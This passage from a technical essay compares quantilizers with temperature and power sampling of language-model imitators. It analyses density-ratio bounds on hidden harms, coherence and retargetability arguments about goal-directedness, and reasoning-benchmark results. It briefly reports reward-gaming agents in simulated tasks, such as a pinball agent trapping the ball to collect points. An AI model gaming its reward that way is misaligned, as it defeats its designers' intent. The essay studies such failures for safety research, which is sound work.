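Quantilizers were meant to address the danger of rare actions that score well. Sharpening a single choice does better against this danger than the theorem requires, because it makes such actions rarer than they are among people. A quantilizer can make them up to 1/*q* times more common.

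How much weight to give this depends on where hidden costs are likely to be. Carey assumes that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will show them in the demonstrations. If that is right, common actions are mostly harmless and dangerous ones are rare, which favours sharpening. But people also have bad habits. If 60% of programmers leave out a certain security check, an imitator would leave it out 60% of the time. It would do so 69% of the time at *T* = 0.5, and every time with greedy decoding.

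### The limit weakens over long outputs

The density ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios at each step. If an output consists of 100 independent steps, each with a top option of probability 0.9, greedy decoding has a density ratio of 1.11 at each step but 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 37,600, for the whole output. If each step has just one other option, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers the largest ratio only to about 11,000. (With independent steps, token-level tempering and the power distribution are the same.) A quantilizer that ranks whole outputs has a limit of 1/*q*, however long the outputs are.

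A biased coin shows what sort of output has such a large ratio. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so a person tossing the coin would usually get about 60 heads (between 50 and 70 in about 97% of runs) and almost never 100.

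Greedy decoding of an imitator trained on these tosses always gives 100 heads. Heads is the most likely result of each toss, but the base distribution produces the whole sequence only about once in 10²² runs. Trusting the base distribution is no reason to trust such a sequence, because nobody has seen what follows from it. The same can happen with text, where greedy decoding is known to produce repetitive passages that no person would write.

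Milder sharpening also makes unusual outputs more likely. At *T* = 0.5 the simulated coin lands heads 69% of the time. Suppose harm occurs only in runs with 75 or more heads. About 0.1% of ordinary runs qualify, but about 13% of sharpened ones do, so sharpening raises the expected harm roughly a hundredfold. For a single toss at this temperature, it can raise expected harm by a factor of at most 1.15.

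The claim that sharpening suppresses rare harms can also fail for whole outputs, because every long output is individually rare, and a harmful one may still be more likely than any single harmless one. Suppose 1% of an imitator's answers are the same harmful text, and the other 99% are spread evenly over a million harmless answers. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the harmful text a weight of 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. The million harmless answers have a combined weight of about 1 in a million. After rescaling, the model gives the harmful answer 99% of the time.

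Token-level tempering can do the opposite. If the first token separates the harmful text from all the others, a temperature of 0.5 makes the harmful text about a hundred times rarer, at roughly 1 in 10,000. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives an exact formula for the gap between the two methods, which depends on the *Rényi entropy* of each token's possible continuations, a measure of how spread out they are. Here the harmful opening has one continuation and the harmless opening has a million, so the two methods' odds of choosing the harmful opening differ by a factor of a million.

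*Best-of-N* sharpens whole outputs and keeps a limit that doesn't depend on length. It draws *N* outputs from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest score. It can only choose an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output at least once is at most *N* times its base probability. The density ratio therefore can't exceed *N*, whatever the score is.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses this method with the model's own log-likelihood as the score and *N* = 50, so expected hidden cost rises at most fiftyfold. In the coin example, the most likely of 50 runs would have about 71 heads. That is close to the typical result at *T* = 0.5, but there the largest density ratio is about 1.6 million. Reaching 100 heads this way would take around 10²² runs.

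### Quantilizing one step at a time

Quantilizers lose their advantage if they choose step by step. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the best eighth of the options in each of two independent games, it can make a particular pair of choices 64 times as likely as it was in the original distribution, compared with at most 8 times if it picks from the best eighth of all pairs.

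A thought experiment about a trading program shows how a limit on each step can leave the whole sequence almost unrestricted. Every minute the program buys or sells one share, and the base distribution gives each a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as code. Some sequence of trades would spell out a dangerous AI. A program that deliberately produced that sequence would make each trade only twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence would practically never occur by chance. Greedy decoding also picks one option at each step, so the limit on its whole output is just as weak.

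If harms simply add up from step to step, the bound is much tighter. In the example with 100 steps and a top option of probability 0.9, greedy decoding can multiply the expected harm of each step by at most 1.11, so it can multiply the total by at most 1.11 too, instead of 37,600. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* builds on a similar assumption. It extends quantilization to many-step decision problems in which the unknown harm is a penalty added to the reward, and it gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time.

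Additive costs are a reasonable model of some harms, such as a small factual error in each paragraph of a long text. They don't fit computer programs well, because two individually harmless lines can be dangerous together. For text in general, the additive assumption seems too optimistic and the worst-case limit on whole outputs too pessimistic, and there is no obvious rule for finding the right estimate between them.

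### Is quantilizing just optimizing with fewer bits?

One criticism of quantilizers would undercut the guarantee for every method discussed here. The criticism is that a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in *n* bits. Limiting a powerful optimizer's output is an old safety idea that many researchers consider inadequate, so on this view quantilizing is inadequate too.

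The argument works in both directions, up to a constant number of extra bits. To imitate a quantilizer, the optimizer uses a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ strategies on the list belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the optimizer must search about 2ⁿ entries to find one, and naming its position takes about *n* bits. Conversely, if the base distribution gives more probability to strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that takes *n* bits to describe has probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller *q* will do at least as well.

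This seems right about performance, but it doesn't settle whether the method is safe. What *n* bits can specify depends on the code. In a code designed for computer programs, a few hundred bits might be enough to specify something dangerous. If the code is a list of things people would do, then *n* bits can make an action at most about 2ⁿ times as common as it is among people, by the same argument as for best-of-*N*. Twenty bits allow a factor of about a million, which is harmless if the dangerous action is rare enough among people. Because the protection comes from the base distribution, the criticism is strongest where nobody has a base distribution they can trust.

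Measured in bits, a quantilizer gains little. With *q* = 1/1,024, it gets 10 bits of selection and needs about a thousand draws from the model to find one suitable output. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats this as a drawback, since a developer might do better to use the computation for a larger model or longer training. Greedy decoding of the hundred coin tosses departs from the base distribution by 74 bits with no extra computation, but none of that departure selects for better results.

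### When hidden effects can also be good

Everything so far assumes that an action can be worse than its score but not better. Carey drops this assumption in what he calls the *robust reward problem*. True performance is the sum of the explicit utility *U* and a hidden effect *I*, which may be positive or negative. The agent doesn't know *I*, only that its average over the demonstrated behaviour is at least −*k*, and it looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance.

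The answer depends on what limits there are on the hidden effect:

| Hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can't be better than some limit, but can be arbitrarily bad | A quantilizer |
| Can't be worse than some limit, but can be arbitrarily good | Either the full optimizer or the imitator, depending on the numbers |
| Can be arbitrarily good or bad | Exact imitation |

The top row includes Taylor's case, where the limit is zero. If hidden benefits can be as large as *c*, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra loss of up to (*M* − 1)*c*, because a procedure that takes some actions more often must take others less often and may lose their benefits. This extra loss is up to 0.45*c* at *T* = 0.5 in the five-action example and up to 9*c* for a 0.1-quantilizer.

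If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Any strategy other than exact imitation picks some action more often than people do and another less often. It does worse than people if the first action has a hidden harm and the second has a hidden benefit that exactly offsets that harm when people choose. For example, if A has a hidden effect of −100 and E one of +800, the average under plain imitation is zero, since 40% of −100 is −40 and 5% of +800 is +40. At *T* = 0.5 the average is −51, and making both effects a thousand times larger makes it −51,000. With the signs reversed, the 0.15-quantilizer averages −267.

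This matters in practice because ordinary actions may have large long-term consequences, some very good and some very bad, that roughly cancel out across everything people do. Taylor recognized the problem, and MIRI's announcement lists it as a weakness of quantilizers. It applies to sharpening too, since lowering the temperature removes rare actions whose benefits helped offset the harms. No temperature below 1, however close to 1, keeps a guarantee here unless sharpening leaves the distribution unchanged.

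That standard is very demanding, though. It would also rule out any guarantees about a person who became slightly more consistent in their habits, and few people would consider that change dangerous. Taylor's assumption seems closer to the truth for a narrow task with limited long-term effects, and the size of the density ratio is then worth knowing.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the explicit reward differed from true performance. In a driving task that rewarded being far to the right, an agent trained to maximize the reward stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In a hopping task that rewarded leaning forward, the maximizing agent fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizing agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which the designer was assumed not to want. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate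 only the human attempts with the highest explicit reward.

The quantilizers beat the optimizer on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions, because its hidden effect could never be positive.

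Carey writes that the guarantee may not hold exactly in practice, because the agent sees only samples from the base distribution and the trained quantilizer is only an approximation. A sharpened language model has the same problem, since its density ratios are relative to the model's own probabilities, while the distribution we trust is people's. If the model overestimates how often people take a harmful action by a factor of 10, and sharpening doubles its frequency, the action becomes 20 times as common as it is among people. Sharpening reduces the small excess probability that imitators give to things nobody would write, but it makes errors worse where the model is wrongly confident.

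## Is likelihood a goal?

Sharpening can be seen as optimization with likelihood as the goal. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a system to pursue a reward, produces exactly the power distribution when the reward is the log-likelihood. This challenges the usual reason for calling a sharpened imitator moderate, which is that a quantilizer selects for good results while sharpening only selects for text to which the imitator already assigns high probability.

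### Reward maximization with likelihood as the reward

Developers who train a language model on a reward *r* often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to where it started. They look for the distribution *Q* over complete outputs that maximizes

$$J(Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty. The two sums combine into one:

$$J(Q) = -\beta \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

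The values in the denominator need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, gives a proper distribution, *Q*\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)e^(*r*(*x*)/β)/*Z*, and the objective becomes

$$J(Q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The first term is the same for every *Q*. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so *Q*\* is the only optimal distribution for any reward.

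If the reward is *r*(*x*) = β(α − 1) log *p*(*x*), then e^(*r*/β) is *p*(*x*)^(α−1). Multiplying by *p*(*x*) gives *p*(*x*)^α, so the optimal distribution is the power distribution.

Tomihari and Sato use the plain log-likelihood as the reward, which gives α = 1 + 1/β, the same relation as for a single choice. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, scale the reward by β(α − 1) instead. The penalty weight then drops out, and maximizing the reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from *Q* to the power distribution. They also trained language models on this objective with reinforcement learning. Developers use the same kind of training, with a reward for correct answers instead of log-likelihood, to teach models to solve mathematics problems.

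Training the original imitator also maximizes log-likelihood, but it does so by adjusting the model's probabilities to fit text written by people. Sharpening keeps those probabilities fixed and changes which texts are chosen, so a sharpened sampler is "rewarded" for producing predictable text. The imitator's training does not reward it for making the world's text more predictable.

The equivalence holds for whole outputs. Token-level tempering solves the same problem separately for each next token, and the results needn't add up to a good solution for the whole. The earlier two-token example shows how far off it can be. One output there begins with *a* and has probability 0.40, and three begin with *b* and have 0.20 each. With a reward of log *p* and β = 1, the rounded scores are:

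| Procedure | Average log-likelihood | KL divergence from the imitator | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | −1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Token-level tempering, *T* = 0.5 | −1.40 | 0.02 | −1.41 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | −1.21 | 0.06 | −1.27 |
| Always the mode | −0.92 | 0.92 | −1.83 |

The power distribution necessarily does best on likelihood. Tempering does worse than not sharpening at all, because it moves probability towards *b*, which makes the average output less likely. If likelihood is the goal, ordinary low-temperature sampling can be a bad way to pursue it.

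### Any behaviour maximizes something

Any distribution *Q* that gives positive probability to the same outputs as *p* is also optimal under the KL penalty for some reward, namely β log(*Q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)). For plain imitation, this reward is constant. For a single choice sampled at a temperature of 2, it is a reward for being unlikely. For a sampler that doubles the odds of any text containing the word "blue", it is a reward of β log 2 for containing "blue". Practically every procedure therefore maximizes some reward with a KL penalty, so this fact can't by itself show that a procedure has a goal.

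The same point came up in arguments about how advanced AI will behave. *Coherence arguments* hold that an agent whose preferences break certain consistency rules will follow a strategy even though some alternative does better in at least one situation and never does worse. A very capable agent should therefore look like an expected utility maximizer, and some people inferred that it would be dangerously goal-directed. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* replies that this last step doesn't follow. For any policy, we can define a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes *U* perfectly because it gets 1 at every step.

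AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximizes some utility function. The piece doesn't dispute this, but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise calls Shah's argument technically sound, but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

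Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, argues that whether choices count as incoherent depends on what the utility function covers. Suppose someone pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to continue to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks like a mistake if their utility function covers only which city they are in. But if it covers entire histories of the world, they may like going round in circles, and no series of choices could count as incoherent. Ngo concludes that it is better to discuss goal-directedness openly, as a partly subjective notion, than to rely on formal coherence.

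The charge of triviality has a good answer, which helps the case for treating likelihood as an objective. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that can move from any state to any other at every step and cares only about the state it ends in. Always staying put can't be optimal for this agent unless every final state is equally good. If it stays in one state when it could have moved to a second, the first must be at least as good as the second, and the same reasoning starting from the second state shows the reverse. The claim that the agent maximizes utility could therefore be false, because we fixed in advance that utility depends only on the final state. The claim becomes empty again if the agent can also collect arbitrary rewards along the way.

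Log-likelihood passes this check. It is defined before anyone chooses a sampler, whereas someone writes down Shah's *U* after seeing what the policy does. We can also be wrong about whether a procedure maximizes log-likelihood, as the table above shows for tempering. Whole-output sharpening is therefore optimization, and the remaining question is whether likelihood is a goal in the sense that matters for safety. Three differences between likelihood and expected utility bear on this question: whether the score depends on consequences, whether a designer can swap it for another, and whether the choice changes when the payoffs do.

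### Scoring a text and scoring its results

A program has to estimate what will happen after a chess move to compute its expected utility, but it can look up the move's likelihood in the imitator's output. Two moves that people play equally often have the same likelihood even if one wins and the other loses. Similarly, a paragraph's likelihood doesn't depend on how many people will read it or act on it.

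This test should allow for goals that concern more than how things end up, and Ngo points out that many ordinary goals do. Someone who wants to play a great song in its entirety wouldn't be satisfied by playing the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Someone else may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single snapshot of the world would show whether they had succeeded. These goals still depend on what actually happens, but an output's likelihood doesn't depend on anything that happens after the text is finished.

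Some utility functions fail the test too. If a quantilizer ranked essays by word count, its score would depend no more on an essay's effects in the world than a likelihood sampler's does. The test applies to the score, so it separates quantilization from low-temperature sampling only because Taylor's definition uses expected utility over consequences.

The main difficulty is that whole-output sharpening looks ahead. It multiplies the weight each next token would get under token-level tempering by a factor that depends on the possible continuations. Talwar and colleagues call this factor the *twist*, and it reverses the preference between *a* and *b* in the two-token example. When they trained a model to match the power distribution, they started it at a temperature of 1/α so that it only had to learn the twist.

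Karan and Du describe the power distribution as having "an implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens". "Planning" is a fair word, because the sampler passes over the likeliest next token in favour of one that leads to a likelier complete text. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* treats making an early choice for the sake of a distant result as the case where talk of utility maximization has real content.

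Practical versions resemble search even more closely. Talwar and colleagues found that Karan and Du's algorithm doesn't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. They ran it for 400 steps and compared it with a hill climber, a program that keeps whichever version scores higher. As α increased, the algorithm behaved increasingly like the hill climber, accepting almost only likelier rewrites. They also examined a method that develops 64 partial texts in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. At α = 4, the final 64 texts shared just six distinct beginnings. They describe these samplers as a likelihood-guided search that hardly responds to the value of α.

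So sharpening can involve selection towards an end. Whole-output sharpening selects early tokens for the sake of a finished text, but the end it selects for lies inside the text.

Even that depends on where the text stops. Suppose an imitator of conversations is choosing between two messages. One is a yes-or-no question with probability 0.4, which people answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. The other is an open question with probability 0.6 and ten equally likely answers. With α = 2, sharpening the message alone leaves the yes-or-no question at 31%. Sharpening the message together with the predicted answer raises it to 78%, because people's answers to it are more predictable:

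$$\frac{0.4^2\,(0.9^2+0.1^2)}{0.4^2\,(0.9^2+0.1^2)+0.6^2\,(10\times 0.1^2)} \approx 0.78$$

The sampler would then be choosing messages for their effect on another person, and predictability would work as a goal in the outside world. Token-level tempering of the model's own messages doesn't do this, because it adjusts each token without considering even the model's own text that follows. This look-ahead gives good reason to suspect that power sampling over long interactions selects for outcomes, but no reason to suspect the same of low-temperature sampling as people ordinarily use it.

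### Swapping the score

If a system pursues a goal, giving it a different goal should change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli make this precise in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A decision rule takes some parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single permutation of the parameter's values turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

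In their Pac-Man example, the game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man or with Pac-Man eating a cherry or an apple. If the ghost has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a maximizer picks the ghost. If the ghost and the cherry swap utilities, it picks the cherry. In four of the six ways to assign these utilities, a maximizer picks an ending in which Pac-Man survives. A "stubborn" rule that picks the ghost whatever the utilities are isn't retargetable.

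Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities has the same tendency to favour larger sets of outcomes, for most assignments of utilities. Their result covers agents that minimize utility as well as those that maximize it, so it measures how easily a rule can be steered rather than how good its choices are. Their result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, but an imitator's distribution isn't uniform, and this difference matters.

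Take the five actions from before, with base probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for A to E, and give A a utility of 10, E a utility of 8 and the others less. A 0.15-quantilizer always picks A. If we swap the utilities of A and E, it picks E a third of the time and A two-thirds of the time. A is still more common because the quantilizer can't pick E more than 1/0.15 times as often as people do. With *q* = 0.05, it would always pick E. The limit on the density ratio provides the safety guarantee, but by design it also limits how much a new utility function can change the quantilizer's behaviour.

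Sharpening does not take a utility function as input. A designer can change α, but this alters only how strongly the sampler favours likely outputs, not which outputs it favours. In this respect sharpening resembles the stubborn rule. Someone could object that the imitator's probabilities are themselves the parameter, and that swapping the probabilities of A and E would make greedy decoding pick E. This satisfies the formal definition of retargetability, which is very permissive. Turner and Tadepalli even count picking an ending uniformly at random as trivially retargetable, because it favours the larger set under every setting. But swapping those probabilities changes the forecast of what people do, whereas a quantilizer's utility function can be changed while the forecast stays the same.

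The machinery around the score is another matter. Karan and Du note that earlier work used the same kind of accept-or-reject algorithm to tilt a language model towards an external reward. In the general formula, too, a developer can simply put in a different *r*. With the five actions' original utilities (3, 5, 2, 8 and 10), α = 2 and β = 2, the effect is large:

| Reward in the formula | Chance of D | Chance of E | Expected utility |
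|---|---|---|---|
| 2 log *p* | 3.6% | 0.9% | 3.55 |
| Utility | 30% | 41% | 7.64 |

The first row is ordinary sharpening. If you can compute utilities, one substitution in the code gives you the second. A power sampler isn't fundamentally different from an optimizer for outcomes, and any moderation it has comes from the chosen score.

A more practical worry is that users can direct the model toward a different outcome by changing the prompt, without editing the sampler. A user can ask for a plan to help one candidate win an election, then replace the candidate's name with the rival's, and the model will produce a different plan.

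However, changing the prompt differs from changing a utility function. All the likelihoods in the formulas are conditional on the prompt, so a new prompt changes both the base distribution and the score. The sampler then favours what people would most probably write in response, which may not achieve what the prompt requests. If an imitator sampled at a low temperature is asked for a cure for a disease that nobody can cure, it should give the kind of answer people usually give. A quantilizer with a good enough test for cures would favour the rare proposal that works, if its base distribution contained one.

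Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar limit in reinforcement learning. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too little to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms can't get it to go there. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores far more of the game, is much easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that algorithms become more retargetable as they become more capable. Similarly, as an imitator gets better at reproducing what experts do, a prompt should be able to aim it at more of the outcomes that the people it imitates know how to pursue.

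Prompts also redirect an imitator at a temperature of 1, so the redirection doesn't depend on sharpening. But prompts do weaken the claim about moderation. A sharpened imitator has no built-in outcome to select for, but a user can specify one in a sentence, and the model will then select for it about as well as people do.

### Payoffs reach the imitator through people

A system that pursues an outcome should change its behaviour when a different action becomes the best way to achieve it. This differs from swapping the score because the world changes while the goal stays the same. Suppose an imitator has learned from drivers who take a bridge 70% of the time and a tunnel 30%, and the bridge then closes. Suppose also that a quantilizer ranks the routes by predicted arrival time, using a traffic model that includes the closure.

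| Chance of choosing the bridge | Imitator | *T* = 0.5 | 0.3-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Bridge closed, context doesn't mention it | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| Bridge closed, context mentions it | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |

In the second row, the imitator heads for a closed bridge and a lower temperature makes it do so more consistently. The quantilizer switches because its score depends on arrival times. (If its traffic model were out of date, it would make the same mistake.)

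The third row is harder to explain away. Drivers who know about the closure take the tunnel, so a model that predicts them well must predict that they will. Sharpening then makes the model choose the tunnel almost every time. The imitator has no preference about arrival times, but its probabilities reflect the drivers' preference. Similarly, the most likely answer to a request for a business plan is a plan whose steps a person would choose for their expected results.

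This can be put in a stronger form. Economists and psychologists often model people as Boltzmann-rational, in the sense introduced earlier. If people really behaved this way and shared one utility function, and τ measures how random their choices are, then

$$p(a)^{\alpha} \;\propto\; e^{\alpha U(a)/\tau}$$

For a single choice, sharpening would keep the person's utilities the same and divide their randomness, τ, by α. If two options had utilities of 3 and 2 and τ were 1, people would pick the better one 73% of the time. The model would pick it 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5 and 98% of the time at *T* = 0.25. Greedy decoding would always pick it, making the model a full maximizer. Ranking actions by likelihood would give the same order as ranking them by utility, so a quantilizer would select the same actions either way.

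This argument holds only to the extent that people's choices follow the real payoffs. In the invented chess position, the recapture has an expected score of 0.55 and the retreat 0.50, and players choose the recapture twice as often. The sacrifice has an expected score of 0.90, so if each extra 0.05 doubled a move's popularity, players would choose it 128 times as often as the recapture. Only 1% of them play it, perhaps because they misjudge it or never consider it. At best, an imitator's probabilities reflect the payoffs people believe in, mixed with habit and with whatever options occur to them.

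People also differ in what they want. Suppose 60% of a town's residents write letters in favour of a new road and 40% write against it. If an imitator treats whether to support the road as a single choice, it writes in favour about 69% of the time at *T* = 0.5. This shifts the letters towards the more common goal, but neither group would choose that result, it isn't a compromise between them, and no single utility function belonging to the residents explains it.

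This seems to me the most important of the objections, and it changes what the claim about moderation can mean. A sharpened imitator's output reflects goals because the people it imitates have them. A model that imitates fraudsters will produce fraudulent plans, and a lower temperature will make those plans more typical of fraudsters but no less fraudulent. Sharpening does not add a separate search for actions that serve those goals better than people realize. For a single choice, it keeps the options ranked by how often people choose them.

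## When does choosing likelier outputs give better results?

Sharpening shifts probability toward the imitator's likelier outputs, so it improves results only if those outputs tend to be better. This is often true for mathematics and programming problems, where sharpening can raise a model's accuracy almost as much as reinforcement learning does.

### How results change as α rises

Let *V*(*x*) be any number that describes how well or badly an output turns out. It could be a utility, a hidden cost, or simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write E_α[*V*] for its average under the power distribution *p*_α. Differentiating the formula for the power distribution gives

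$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(x)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(x)\Big(\log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p]\Big)$$

As α rises, an output gains probability if its log-likelihood is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying both sides by *V*(*x*) and adding up over all outputs gives the rate at which the average result changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[V] = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[V \log p] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[V]\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(V, \log p)$$

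The right-hand side is the *covariance* of *V* and the log-likelihood. It is positive when outputs with a high *V* tend to be likely, and negative when they tend to be unlikely. All the averages are taken under *p*_α, so the covariance can change as α rises.

Tomihari and Sato prove this identity for any numerical reward. They also scored a model's answers to mathematics problems with artificial rewards, some increasing with log-likelihood and others decreasing. The gain from power sampling increased roughly in line with the covariance, as the identity predicts.

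In the five-action example, where A to E have utilities of 3, 5, 2, 8 and 10, the covariance under plain imitation is −0.94. Expected utility therefore initially falls by 0.94 per unit of α. By α = 2, the rate of decline has slowed to 0.34 per unit, and expected utility has dropped from 4.15 to 3.55. If the same utilities are reassigned in descending order, from 10 for A to 2 for E, the covariance starts at +1.43 and expected utility rises.

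Selecting by utility carries no such risk to expected utility. The KL-penalized optimizer from the previous section multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ*U*(*x*)), where λ = 1/β, and then rescales. The same differentiation, now with respect to λ, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[U] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(U, U) = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(U) \ge 0$$

As λ increases, expected utility rises at a rate equal to the variance of utility, which is never negative. With the original utilities of the five actions, the initial rate is 4.83 per unit of λ. Similarly, lowering *q* in a utility-ranked quantilizer removes the lowest-utility actions that remain, so the average utility of the rest can't fall.

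Sharpening has this guarantee only for its own score, the log-likelihood. Neither sharpening nor tilting by utility has one for hidden costs. Sharpening raises expected hidden cost when costly outputs tend to be likely, and tilting by utility raises it when costly outputs tend to have high utility.

Token-level tempering follows a slightly different rule for long outputs. The relevant covariance is between *V* and a sum over tokens, where each term is the token's log-probability minus the average at that position. A text that uses the most likely token at every step can have a high sum even if the whole text is unlikely. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce even the average log-likelihood, as in the two-token example.

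### Four cases for right and wrong answers

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, apply the identity to tasks where every output is either correct or incorrect. If *P* is the proportion of correct outputs at a given α, the covariance simplifies to

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta$$

Here δ is the average log-likelihood of the correct outputs minus that of the incorrect ones, again under *p*_α. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is small when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. Equivalently, the log-odds of a correct output change at the rate δ with respect to α. If δ stayed at 2 while α rose from 1 to 2, the odds would grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

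But δ usually changes with α too, at a rate equal to the variance of log-likelihood among correct outputs minus the variance among incorrect ones. As α grows without limit, each group's average log-likelihood approaches that of its likeliest member, so the sign of δ eventually depends only on whether the likeliest output overall is correct.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish four cases by the sign of δ at α = 1 and in the limit. The table gives an invented example of each, with the percentage of correct outputs at several values of α.

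| Effect of sharpening | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | One at 0.30 | Seven at 0.10 | 30% | 56% | 92% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Helps, then hurts | Two at 0.20 | One at 0.25, 35 at 0.01 | 40% | 55% | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| Hurts, then helps | One at 0.25, 35 at 0.01 | Two at 0.20 | 60% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| Hurts | Seven at 0.10 | One at 0.30 | 70% | 44% | 8% | 0.1% | 0% |

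In the second row, the correct outputs are likelier than most of the incorrect ones, but the single likeliest output is wrong. Mild sharpening helps by removing the 35 rare mistakes, but stronger sharpening concentrates probability on the one common mistake. The third row is the second with the correct and incorrect outputs swapped, and the fourth is the first with the same swap. The signs of δ at the two ends don't determine its sign in between, since δ could be positive at both ends and negative for some intermediate α.

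The best α also differs between real questions. Xiao and colleagues took 20 problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and sampled answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at α = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Of the five problems whose curves they show, one had its highest accuracy at α = 16, another was already perfect at α = 2, and the other three did best at an intermediate setting. Using α = 4 for every problem gave an average accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using the best setting for each. The best single choice, α = 2, was still 13 points lower.

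### Results on reasoning problems

Huang and colleagues tested their method of keeping the likeliest of 50 answers on seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. The method was more accurate than a single random draw for every combination of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, but it did so on at least one task for each model. Correct answers also tended to have higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones in every combination the researchers examined.

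Most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 draws. More draws sometimes reduced accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be very informative or because the likeliest answers were too short to contain any reasoning.

Karan and Du compared plain sampling, a temperature of 0.25 and power sampling at α = 4. They also tested a version of each model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved when it gave one answer to each. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

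| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Without any training, power sampling comes within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH500 and beats it on HumanEval, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation and gives 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains on MATH500.

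Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were less consistent. This benchmark has 805 everyday requests with no single correct answer, and a language model judges whether each response is better than one by GPT-4 Turbo. With plain sampling, Qwen2.5-7B won 7.05% of these comparisons. A temperature of 0.25 reduced this to 5.29%, while power sampling raised it to 8.59%. Low temperature helped the other two models, and for Phi-3.5-mini it did slightly better than power sampling. These results show that the large gains from low temperature in mathematics need not extend to open-ended writing, but they are only weak evidence that sharpening harms it.

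### Why does power sampling work?

Karan and Du attribute the better results to the power distribution's look-ahead, which steers it away from early tokens that leave only unlikely continuations. They cite evidence that such tokens often precede reasoning errors. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) supports this account with a method that estimates the look-ahead directly. At each step, the method takes the most promising next tokens, generates several short continuations of each, and favours tokens whose continuations are likely. It was at least as accurate as the original algorithm and more than ten times faster.

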